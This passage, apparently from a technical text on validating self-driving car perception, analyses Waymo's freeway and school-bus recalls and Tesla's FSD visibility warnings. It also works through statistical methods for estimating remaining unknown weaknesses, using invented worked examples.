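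The problem came back, and in November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in which its cars entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States and filed a new recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company said that a car might enter a closed lane and keep driving there "in unusual circumstances", that nobody had been hurt, and that it was still working on the remedy. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) also places the recall after the state's ban. The fleet had grown by then, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488.

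Staying off freeways prevents cars from entering a freeway closure for any reason, whether they miss a sign, misjudge a gap between cones or fail in a way nobody has thought of. A software repair must address each cause separately. The cars got in differently in the April and May events, so a test on the known cases would have been weak evidence of how they would handle the next closure.

Waymo's July report also gives no measured rate at which the updated cars still entered closed lanes. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1% of closures, a developer would need them to pass 299 independent closures without entering any. Seven cars at the same roadworks would not count as seven independent cases. The developer could collect many of the cases in simulation or with a safety driver before lifting a restriction, if the closures differ enough from one another.

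Waymo's other November recall concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. After one car followed an officer's directions, something briefly hid the officer and a collision followed. An operating restriction would have been hard to define, because an officer may step into almost any intersection after an accident or a power cut. Waymo updated the software instead, finishing on 6 November.

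### What runtime monitors measure

A safeguard has two parts: a monitor that raises an alarm, and a response, such as slowing down or warning a driver. Some monitors measure a condition. A light sensor, for example, can tell the invented car that it is on an unlit road. Others estimate whether the model's output is wrong, and these use one of several kinds of evidence:

- The model's confidence. Detectors give each box a score, and a low score suggests that the box may be wrong.
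- Disagreement. The car runs several networks on the same image and raises an alarm if their answers differ.
- Unfamiliarity. The monitor measures how far an image is from the training images, usually in an embedding.

These estimates work less well for misses than for false detections, because when the detector misses a person, there is no box and so no score to distrust. The car could also use boxes that score just below the usual threshold, but this is the same as lowering the threshold and causes more false alarms.

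The filter in SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake by Borg and colleagues, is an example of the easier task. By rejecting images unlike the training data, it cut false detections by 97%. At 10 images per second, with errors spread evenly, that would reduce false detections from one every 24 seconds to one every 14 minutes. But because the filter only rejects detections, it cannot recover a pedestrian the network missed.

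A monitor's detection rate is the share of dangerous cases in which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it does. A monitor can be useless on the road even if its false-alarm rate per image looks tiny. At 80 km/h and 10 images per second, the invented car takes 450 images per kilometre. If a monitor raised a false alarm on 0.1% of them, independently, it would raise one about every 2.2 km. The retrained network misses a distant pedestrian in the car's path only once in about 900,000 km, so there would be about 400,000 false alarms for each miss.

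If the car braked hard at every alarm, nobody could use it. The developers could remove many false alarms by requiring an alarm to persist for three more images, but the car travels almost 7 m in that time. It needs 52 m to stop, so the delay would use up most of the 8 m margin for a pedestrian who first comes into view at 60 m.

A gentler response has to start earlier. To slow from 80 to 65 km/h at a comfortable 2 m/s², the car needs about 53 m, including its reaction time, and it must finish slowing at least 40 m before the pedestrian. The monitor would therefore have to raise the alarm about 93 m from the pedestrian, where the detector is even less likely to find anyone. The light sensor can easily trigger this early because it responds to darkness on the road and doesn't need to detect the pedestrian. The effect is much like a night speed limit that applies only where it is dark.

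### When the monitor and the model fail together

A monitor is only as good as its detection rate on the cases the model gets wrong:

remaining miss rate = model's miss rate × (1 − monitor's detection rate among the model's misses)

Suppose the developers train a small second network to raise an alarm whenever a pedestrian may be ahead, and the car treats each alarm as a detection. They test it on the 400 people in the development set:

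| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor stays silent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector finds the person | 307 | 49 | 356 |
| Detector misses the person | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| All | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The monitor detects 320 of the 400 people, or 80%, but the detector had already found most of them. The monitor catches only 13 of the detector's 44 misses, or 30%, so 31 people remain undetected and the miss rate is 7.8%, above the 5% limit. If the monitor's errors were independent of the detector's, it would catch 80% of the misses and lower the miss rate to about 2.2%, within the limit.

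The likely reason in these invented numbers is that both networks use the same camera and learned from the same images. A faint figure against a dark hedge is hard for both. Several copies of the detector would have the same problem, since they can all wrongly agree that the road is empty. A monitor that uses different information, such as lidar or heat, is more likely to catch these cases, although the thermal camera example shows that a different sensor doesn't guarantee independence.

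Developers should therefore report a monitor's detection rate on the model's errors as well as its overall rate. Estimating the rate on errors takes more data than developers might expect. With 13 of 44 errors detected, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 18–44%, so the remaining miss rate could be about 6% to 9%, before allowing for uncertainty in the detector's 11% miss rate.

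### Tesla's visibility warnings

The best-documented on-road failure of such a safeguard involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver assistance system that a human driver must supervise. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which closes the first stage of the investigation, states that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before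 the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

This looks like the failure in the invented table. The glare that hides a car from a camera-based driving system can also affect a monitor that depends on those cameras. But NHTSA does not establish that glare is why the warnings failed, and a badly chosen alarm threshold could have had the same effect.

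When the response is a warning, timing matters as much as detection. A driver who takes 3 seconds to react at 80 km/h travels 67 m before braking and another 41 m while braking on a dry road. A useful warning would have to come at least 108 m before an obstacle that the cameras may not show at all. The monitor therefore has to warn about poor visibility rather than wait until FSD loses track of a particular car.

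Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, 3 of the 9 incidents if the cars had had it. A companion document with the same title, in which NHTSA opened the second stage, therefore extends the concern to the updated system. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles and adds six more recent incidents for analysis.

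The nine incidents can't be used to estimate the monitor's detection rate, because they were included in the investigation for ending in crashes. Drives on which a timely warning let the driver take over would not appear there. The count may also be too low, because Tesla described limits in its data and labels that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, the regulator asked for the figures that would settle much of this:

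- how often each version of the monitor was right and wrong, including its false alarms
- how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or airborne dust
- how much time passed between the first appearance of the obstruction, its recognition, the alert and the handover to the driver
- why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime
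- whether changes that reduced unnecessary braking also made the system miss more

The last question matters because developers can always reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, and drivers would notice that improvement but not the valid warnings they no longer get. Tesla had until 12 August to reply. The letter is a request for evidence, not a finding of a defect, and the engineering analysis was still open when NHTSA sent it.

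### Choosing a remedy

| | Retraining | Restriction | Runtime safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Enough on its own only if the errors that continue in the meantime are tolerable | The best immediate response to a life-threatening weakness | Needs a backup if one missed alarm could kill somebody |
| Exposure | Most worthwhile for common conditions, which also supply more data | Cheapest for rare conditions | Suits rare conditions that appear without notice |
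| Recognisability | The car does not need to recognise the condition | Somebody or something must recognise it before entry | The car must recognise it during the drive, in time to act |
| Repair time | Weeks to months, with regression tests | Hours to days if the developer controls the fleet | Months, because the monitor needs its own tests |
| Side effects | Errors on other slices | Slower or cancelled trips, new risks in traffic | False alarms, and drivers who learn to ignore them |

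If a weakness is severe and the condition is recognisable, it makes sense to restrict operation first and repair the weakness afterwards. Waymo did this with the work zones. With the floods, it restricted driving and was still developing the repair when it filed its report. If the condition is not recognisable in advance, developers can either add a runtime safeguard or impose a wider restriction that covers it, such as staying off freeways altogether. A wider restriction rules out more driving but requires less knowledge of the cause.

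For the invented car, the developers choose the old network with night limits of 65 km/h on dry roads and 55 km/h on wet ones, if the crash data on slow vehicles don't show a greater danger of being hit from behind. They also start work on the thermal camera.

The developers write down in advance the conditions for lifting the limits, because pressure to lift them will grow once drivers complain. They could lift the limits on lit streets first, but only with a retrained network that no longer does worse on children at dusk and that passes the 208-person test on lit streets. If the network's true miss rate there is the measured 4%, it has only about a 16% chance of passing, so the developers should improve it before they use up the test set.

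## Did Waymo's school-bus fix hold on the road?

After its cars drove past stopped school buses in 2025, Waymo changed the software and kept its normal hours of service. For problems on flooded roads and in closed freeway lanes, it instead restricted where the cars could drive. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off.

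### One media report, then 19 violations

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to students getting off. Waymo said the bus had blocked the driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

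NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. It knew of only one case. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) rates the likelihood of earlier similar incidents as high.

The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District (ISD), in Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras. No bus driver had reported a Waymo car, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the cameras had recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November.

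Austin ISD (2025) told Waymo in a letter on 20 November that its cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week. In one case, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied, whether it had a software fix and whether it would file a recall.

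A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had refused to stop driving during those hours (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The restriction would have suspended its service for about eight hours every school day, including both rush hours, but it would have prevented most school-bus violations in Austin, whatever their cause.

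### Why the cars drove on

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December 2025 for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes moved off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. Waymo says this happened only after a software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The defect was therefore a kind of slice regression, caused by a general update.

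"School bus" describes that situation correctly but doesn't explain the failure, because the cars had recognised the buses well enough to slow down for them. A developer who took the name to mean a perception problem might have ordered thousands of pictures of school buses, which would not have changed how the software prioritised its actions. In the terms of ISO 21448, the triggering condition was closer to "the car is yielding to a school bus and predicts that it is blocking a priority vehicle". Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for a bus with active signals takes precedence over getting out of the way.

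Outsiders noticed the problem, but so did Waymo, which says its own field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then drove on. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, though Waymo does not say where the event it detected took place. In October its engineers found the cause while investigating an increased rate of such passes. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that automatic slice discovery found the problem. Austin ISD's cameras provided a count that was independent of the company's monitoring.

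The recalled defect doesn't seem to have caused every violation. Waymo attributes 12 citations to it, all from 25 September to 14 November, but Austin alone recorded 19 violations by then. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the first case happened in May, it came three months before the release that Waymo blames.

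### Did the violations stop after the update?

Austin ISD complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the update itself, because Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November and the last violation was on 14 November. The cars involved may still have been running the old software.

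Later violations are harder to explain this way. By 1 December, the district had issued Waymo a 20th citation. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) describes footage from 19 December in which a Waymo car appeared to slow down without fully stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. By late January the district's total was 24 according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, or 23 according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). Atlanta's total had risen from six to nine.

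The observed violation rate in Austin fell from 1.5 to about 0.8 per school week. The first 19 violations came in about 12 weeks, and the next five came in about nine weeks, or six without the Thanksgiving and winter holidays. If the true rate had not changed, chance would still produce a drop at least this large about 15% of the time, so these figures are compatible both with a fix that removed half of the violations and with one that removed none.

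### A data collection with seven school buses

In December, Waymo and the district also collected data together. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, two Waymo cars spent four hours with seven buses of different makes. Waymo told The Independent that they had recorded "various light patterns and conditions" and that it was reviewing what it had learned. The apparent goal, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), was to improve the cars' ability to recognise and respond to school bus signals.

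This was targeted data collection, but it addressed a different possible weakness from the one in the recall. The recall concerned cars that overestimate how much they are blocking a bus, which calls for a change in their priorities. More examples may be needed if a car misreads an unusual pattern of flashing lights, so Waymo's choice of data suggests that it had not ruled out a recognition problem.

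Seven buses might be enough to discover that the cars misread the lights of a particular make, but not to estimate how often they misread school buses in general.

School Transportation News reports two or three more violations after the collection. Waymo was still reviewing the data in January and had not said that any software trained on it was in the cars, so these violations do not show that the data failed to help. Waymo has also not published a test comparing the cars before and after such training. Without that kind of comparison, which the laboratory experiments on targeted data included, the Austin collection adds little evidence on whether targeting works.

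Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair because all the cars run the same software, so one citation for each of 20 cars looks like 20 offences by the same driver. But a successful fix to that software should reach every car at once, which makes the continuing violations more worrying.

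### The remote assistant who answered "No"

One later incident had a cause not mentioned in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened an investigation into the Austin violations on 23 January 2026. The agency published its preliminary account as *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

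Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January, an unoccupied Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction, in clear weather and daylight. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and there were no collisions.

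Here the car had stopped and sent the right question to a human assistant. Waymo's November change stops the car from prioritizing clearing the road, but that wouldn't help if the assistant tells the car that the bus has no active signals. Better images or a clearer question on the assistant's screen might help, as might a rule that keeps the car waiting while it detects an extended stop arm. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It is also investigating a violation two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

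The known incidents differ enough that a single repair may not have been able to prevent them all:

| Incident | What happened | Would the November update have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus | Unclear; Waymo says the lights and stop sign were not visible |
| The 12 citations in the recall report | The cars slowed or stopped, then drove on too early | Yes, by Waymo's account |
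| Austin, 19 December 2025 | The car appeared to slow down without stopping while two people crossed | Unclear |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant gave the waiting car a wrong answer | Probably not |

In a separate accident on 23 January, a Waymo car struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica. The accident does not appear to have involved a school bus.

### NHTSA's recall query

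On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency says most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. It will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

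A query allows NHTSA to ask for evidence and can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed. The public notice contains few numbers. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the notice, reports that NHTSA lists eight citations from Austin and keeps both Waymo's own count and the total confidential.

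Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses, had received no citations since March 2026, and would answer NHTSA's questions, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

Even if most incidents came after the fix, the incident rate could still have fallen, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty release had been on most of the fleet for only about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA opened the query almost a year later. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 25 in the 11.5 months after the update, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 78%.

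Waymo's reply makes that favourable reading less likely. If no incidents occurred after February, all 25 happened within three and a half months of the update, and the monthly rate fell by only 29%. But incidents can occur without a citation, so the two statements may not refer to the same events.

If Waymo's claim is accurate, something probably improved in 2026. At 0.8 violations per school week, Austin alone would have issued about 16 citations between April and early November, so a count of zero would be very unlikely by chance. This calculation assumes that the cameras kept working and that Waymo drove as much near schools as before. But an improvement that began in March is poor evidence that the previous November's software update worked. Later software, different instructions for remote assistants or routes that avoid school buses could also have caused it.

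### What data would settle the question?

The most important missing number is how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus with active signals. At 1.5 violations a week, the failure rate would be 1.5% if the fleet had 100 such encounters a week and 0.15% if it had 1,000. Blad reports that Waymo's chief safety officer gave a rough national figure of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly." He did not say how many involved flashing lights or an extended stop arm.

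KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) quotes Waymo's claim that the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The same gap makes this claim impossible to check. Austin ISD records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. Waymo's 24 illegal passes are few by comparison, but the company also operates only a small share of the city's vehicles.

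In an information request of 3 December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked how many times each Waymo vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked about the software version, the cause and any remote assistance in each incident. With such data, Waymo or NHTSA could establish whether the repair worked:

- **Violations per encounter, before and after each software release.** The figures should be separate for each city and include passes that led to no citation.
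- **A count that doesn't depend on the cars.** A car that fails to recognise a school bus may not log an encounter at all. Matching the cars' positions with bus locations and stop-arm footage would reveal such cases.
- **A cause for each violation.** If early departures to clear the road had stopped but errors by remote assistants continued, the recall repair would have worked and the overall problem would remain.
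- **The same encounters with old and new software.** Waymo could replay recorded encounters in simulation with only the priority rule changed. This would separate its effect from that of the other school-bus improvements in the same release.

Waymo's cars probably encounter enough stopped school buses to test the fix quickly. To show with 95% confidence that they illegally pass fewer than 1 in 10,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a violation. At 3,000 suitable encounters a week, that would take ten school weeks.

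## What do the slices found say about weaknesses not found?

Suppose that two years later, the developers of the invented detector have found and repaired 50 error slices, and they find no others in their latest search. This does not show that few unknown hazardous scenarios remain. ISO 21448 requires evidence about such scenarios. ASAM, a standards association in the car industry, describes part of the standard's goal as proof that the likelihood of meeting further unknown and unsafe scenarios is "sufficiently low". The developers need other data to estimate that likelihood, because the number of repairs does not measure it.

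### Why a list of repairs is weak evidence

A search can run out of new slices simply because the remaining weaknesses involve conditions that are missing from its images or its tags.

The number of slices is also a poor measure of risk, because some weaknesses cause far more failures than others. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Suppose a car has 60 such weaknesses and three others that each cause a failure every 5 years. Repairing all 60 rare ones would prevent only about 2% of its failures, while repairing one of the other three would prevent about 33%.

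Each repair also changes the network and may weaken it elsewhere. After 50 repairs, the developers will have run most of their searches on networks they no longer use.

Searching for rare conditions can still be a very good way to find weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues compare tests spread evenly over types of scenario with tests drawn at random from ordinary driving, and conclude that neither is always better. The following invented figures illustrate their argument for 1,000 tests and 50 types of scenario:

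| | Weakness in a rare type of scenario | Weakness in a common type of scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all driving scenarios | 0.1% | 30% |
| Chance of failure in a scenario of this type | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of failure in any scenario | 1 in 10,000 | 30 in 10,000 |
| Chance that 1,000 random tests reveal it | 10% | 95% |
| Chance that 1,000 evenly spread tests reveal it | 88% | 18% |

The evenly spread tests usually find the rare weakness and miss the common one, which causes 30 times as many failures. A slice search has a similar bias if it ranks groups by error rate, because that ranking does not account for how common each group is. Its results can guide repairs, but they are not a representative sample of failures on the road.

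### Predicting slices outside the test set

HiBug2 has two ways to predict error slices that the test set may not contain. Tag substitution takes a slice already found and replaces one tag with the most similar tag for the same attribute, as measured by CLIP's text embeddings. In the other method, a GPT model suggests difficult combinations of tags without any information about the tested model.

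Chen and colleagues generated 100 predicted slices for the bear classifier, 20 for the pose model and 40 for the street-image detector. They then compared the average performance on these slices with the model's overall performance:

| Method | Bear classifier | Pose model | Street-image detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag substitution | 7.6% lower | 34.5% lower | 64.6% lower |
| Suggestions from the GPT model | 18.4% lower | 27.2% lower | 18.0% lower |

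(The paper's introduction attributes the 64.6% to classification, but its results table lists it under object detection.)

All six averages are lower, so both methods seem to predict weak groups. The result also suggests that a finished search can miss weak slices. If a team can often get another weak slice by changing one tag in a known one, the original list was incomplete.

However, we can't tell from the experiment how many predictions were right, because an average over 40 slices could be low if all 40 are weak or if a few are very weak. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with randomly chosen combinations of tags, some of which would be weak too. Chen and colleagues don't say which images they tested the predictions on, so it is hard to judge how far these slices lay outside the original data.

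Both methods also rely on the existing list of attributes and tags. They could use the invented detector's errors on crouching people in fog to predict that it will miss a crouching person in the rain, but only if "crouching" and "rain" are already on the list. They also return a list of suspected weaknesses without estimating how many others are missing from it.

### Comparing two searches

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called capture–recapture, and a team could try it with slices:

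estimated total = slices found by search A × slices found by search B / slices found by both

Suppose the 50 slices came from two searches. Search A found 40 and search B found 30, with 20 found by both, so B found half of A's slices. If B finds half of all slices, its 30 imply a total of 60, which leaves 10 unfound. Even if all the assumptions hold, random variation makes the total uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 50 to 70.

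The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every slice is equally easy to find. In practice, two searches of the same images with similar tags tend to find the same obvious slices and miss the same obscure ones. The 60 slices might be only those that the tags can describe, and the detector might have 40 more weaknesses in conditions that neither search could detect. The searches would then return the same counts of 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate would still be 10 unfound slices when the true number is 50.

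The formula can also overestimate the total. If A searches tags and B clusters embeddings, they may tend to find different kinds of weakness and so have few slices in common. With only 5 in common, the formula would give a total of 240.

The developers must also decide when two slices are the same. "Night and dark clothing" and "distant pedestrians at night" had different names but reflected the same weakness. If the developers count them as different, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. The method therefore works poorly for tools that return thousands of overlapping slices, unless the developers first group the slices by cause.

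Capture–recapture is most useful as a warning that many weaknesses remain unfound. A small overlap between two similar searches suggests this, whereas a large overlap may only mean that both searches miss the same kinds of weakness. The overlap does not show how often the unfound weaknesses will matter on the road.

### Failures that have happened only once

Records of failures during real driving are better suited to that question. In another invented example, the developers have driven the current version of the car for 20,000 hours with safety drivers on board. The safety drivers had to brake 600 times because the car had not reacted to somebody. Engineers sort these failures by cause into 60 kinds. Most kinds occurred several times, but 18 occurred only once.

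The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the kinds seen once to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind:

chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all failures = 18 / 600 = 3%

A failure of a kind seen only once was new when it happened and has not recurred. If such failures make up 3% of the record, then about 3% of failures in the near future will probably also be of new kinds. The car has 30 failures per 1,000 hours, so about 0.9 per 1,000 hours should be of kinds nobody has seen.

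This limits what repairs can achieve. If the developers fixed all 60 known kinds perfectly and caused no new failures, the failure rate would fall from 30 to about 0.9 per 1,000 hours. The remaining failures would come from kinds not yet found, so the number of known kinds fixed would not affect their rate.

The estimate depends on several conditions:

- **Future driving must resemble the past.** The 3% doesn't apply to another city, or to winter if the team drove only in summer.
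- **The failures must be independent.** If one badly marked building site caused 100 of the 600 failures in a week, those 100 are closer to a single event.
- **The team must notice the failures.** A missed pedestrian who stepped back onto the kerb may never enter the record.
- **The engineers must sort consistently.** If they split "person behind a parked vehicle" by the make of the vehicle, they might have 60 kinds seen once instead of 18, and the estimate would be 10%.

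Chance matters too. If another 10 kinds occurred exactly twice, the 95% interval for the 3% would be about 1% to 5%.

The slices from a search can't replace the 600 failures in this formula. An algorithm chose the slices for their errors, and they overlap, so they don't appear at the rate the car would meet them. The developers need a record of failures from ordinary driving instead.

### Is the supply of surprises running out?

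A closely related method looks at when each new kind appeared. JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), a German consultancy's report on its part in a research project, describes test cars that record driving scenarios and compare each one with a database. The time at which each new scenario appears goes into the Crow-AMSAA model, which reliability engineers use to follow how a product improves during testing. In its usual form, the model is

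kinds found after t hours = a × t^b

rate of new kinds after t hours = b × kinds found / t

If b is below 1, new kinds become rarer as driving continues. In the invented record, b = 0.3 would give a rate of 0.3 × 60 / 20,000, or again 0.9 new kinds per 1,000 hours. After 40,000 hours, the rate would fall to about 0.55. The team would have to drive about 540,000 hours in total to reduce it to 0.09, a tenth of the present rate.

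JHP presents this as a practical way to estimate the unknown risk in ISO 21448, but its report gives no figures from an actual campaign. It also counts new scenarios, many of which are harmless. For a safety estimate, the team should count new kinds of failure instead, or multiply the rate of new scenarios by the share that turn out to be dangerous.

Extrapolating the curve is also risky. Zhao and colleagues warn that reliability growth models, which project past improvement into the future, can occasionally be seriously wrong even for a system where they usually work. They consider these models especially problematic for highly reliable software.

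Two cars can have the same rate of previously unseen kinds of failure today but differ greatly in how far that rate will fall as developers find and repair them. Suppose one car's 0.9 failures per 1,000 hours come from 9 unseen kinds, each of which occurs once in 10,000 hours. Most of these kinds will appear in the next 20,000 hours. If the developers repair each kind that appears, the rate will fall to about 0.12 per 1,000 hours.

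The other car's 0.9 failures per 1,000 hours come from 90,000 unseen kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 million hours. In the next 20,000 hours, the developers will again see about 18 new failures, nearly all of different kinds. Repairing those 18 kinds leaves 89,982, so the rate stays at about 0.9. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, has warned of such a "heavy tail" of surprises that are individually very rare but common in total.

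The developers can look for signs of a heavy tail by tracking how often they find new kinds of weakness. If that rate hardly falls over time, repairing one kind after another won't solve the problem, and the car needs a more general defence, such as slowing down whenever its sensors give conflicting readings.

### Have all types of scenario appeared?

Instead of waiting for failures, a team can ask whether its data contains every type of scenario the car will meet. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, review approaches to this question. They describe a method by Hauer and colleagues that calculates the probability that a type of scenario with a given frequency has not yet appeared in a set of driving data. In the simplest case, with independent scenarios, it is

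probability that the type has not appeared = (1 − frequency)^(number of recorded scenarios)

If a type makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, the probability that it has not yet appeared falls to 5% after 30,000 recorded scenarios. But there could be many such types. If there are 100, about 5 will still be missing at that point. To be 95% sure that all 100 have appeared, the team needs about 76,000 scenarios.

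The calculation needs the number and frequency of the types that nobody has seen, which the team doesn't know. It can therefore support a conditional statement, such as "if a type makes up at least 1 in 10,000 scenarios, we have probably recorded it", but not the claim that the list is complete. Betschinske and colleagues point out that a poor collection strategy can fail to reach full coverage even with infinitely more data. For example, cars that never drive on mountain roads won't record any scenarios there.

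Even a complete list of types would leave the risk unknown. Zhao and colleagues calculate the overall probability of failure as a sum over all types:

overall probability of failure = sum of (share of driving in each type × probability of failure in that type)

Suppose the types on the invented developers' list make up 99.9% of all scenarios, and tests show a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 for each type. The known types then contribute at most about 1 in 10,000 to the total failure probability. If the car failed in all of the remaining 0.1%, which are of unknown types, those scenarios would contribute 1 in 1,000, or ten times as much. So even with 99.9% coverage, the risk could be much higher than the test results suggest.

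A single test may also poorly represent other scenarios of its type. Scenario-based testing assumes that if a car stops for a pedestrian at 30 m and at 40 m, it will also stop at 35 m. Betschinske and colleagues cite research in which this assumption did not always hold. They also found no specific threshold in the literature for how much coverage is enough.

### Driving without an event

The most direct evidence about unknown weaknesses is a long drive in which nothing goes wrong, because the car is exposed to all conditions on its roads, including those nobody has thought of. If dangerous events occur at a constant rate r and independently of one another, the probability of seeing none in N hours is e^(−rN). When rN is 3, this probability is about 5%, which gives the rule

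95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 / N

A car with no event in 20,000 hours therefore has a rate of at most 0.15 per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. An annex to ISO 21448 uses the same kind of formula to work out how far developers should test an emergency braking system for unwanted braking. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard does not specify the confidence level.

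The bound covers both known and unknown causes, but rare events require very long test distances. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made this problem well known. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate at the time, the formula requires 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

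To show that it meets its target of at most one collision per 20 million km of night driving on main roads, the invented company would need to drive about 60 million km under those conditions without a collision. That would take 100 cars, each driving 480 km a night, nearly three and a half years. The 20,000 hours already driven would amount to only 1.2 million km at 60 km/h, even if all of them had been at night on main roads. If there had been no collisions in that distance, the developers could claim only that the rate is no higher than one per 400,000 km, which is 50 times the target rate.

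Like the small test in the detector's requirement, this test often rejects good systems. A car with half the permitted collision rate has only a 22% chance of completing the 60 million km without a collision. If it has one, it fails, and the developers are not allowed to extend the test afterwards. They could plan from the start to allow one collision, but the test would then have to cover about 95 million km.

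Testing is much easier for common events. JHP compared Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers in the same area. It concluded that road tests in cities need not cover extreme distances to support a comparison, because people crash there fairly often. Road tests can therefore prove some things, but a low rate of minor crashes doesn't establish a low rate of deaths, because the rarest and most serious weaknesses might hardly affect the total number of crashes.

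Strictly speaking, every software update resets the count of kilometres driven. Replaying recordings through the new software can replace some of the driving if the sensors have not changed and the developers did not use the recordings to find slices or train the network.

### Ways to need fewer kilometres

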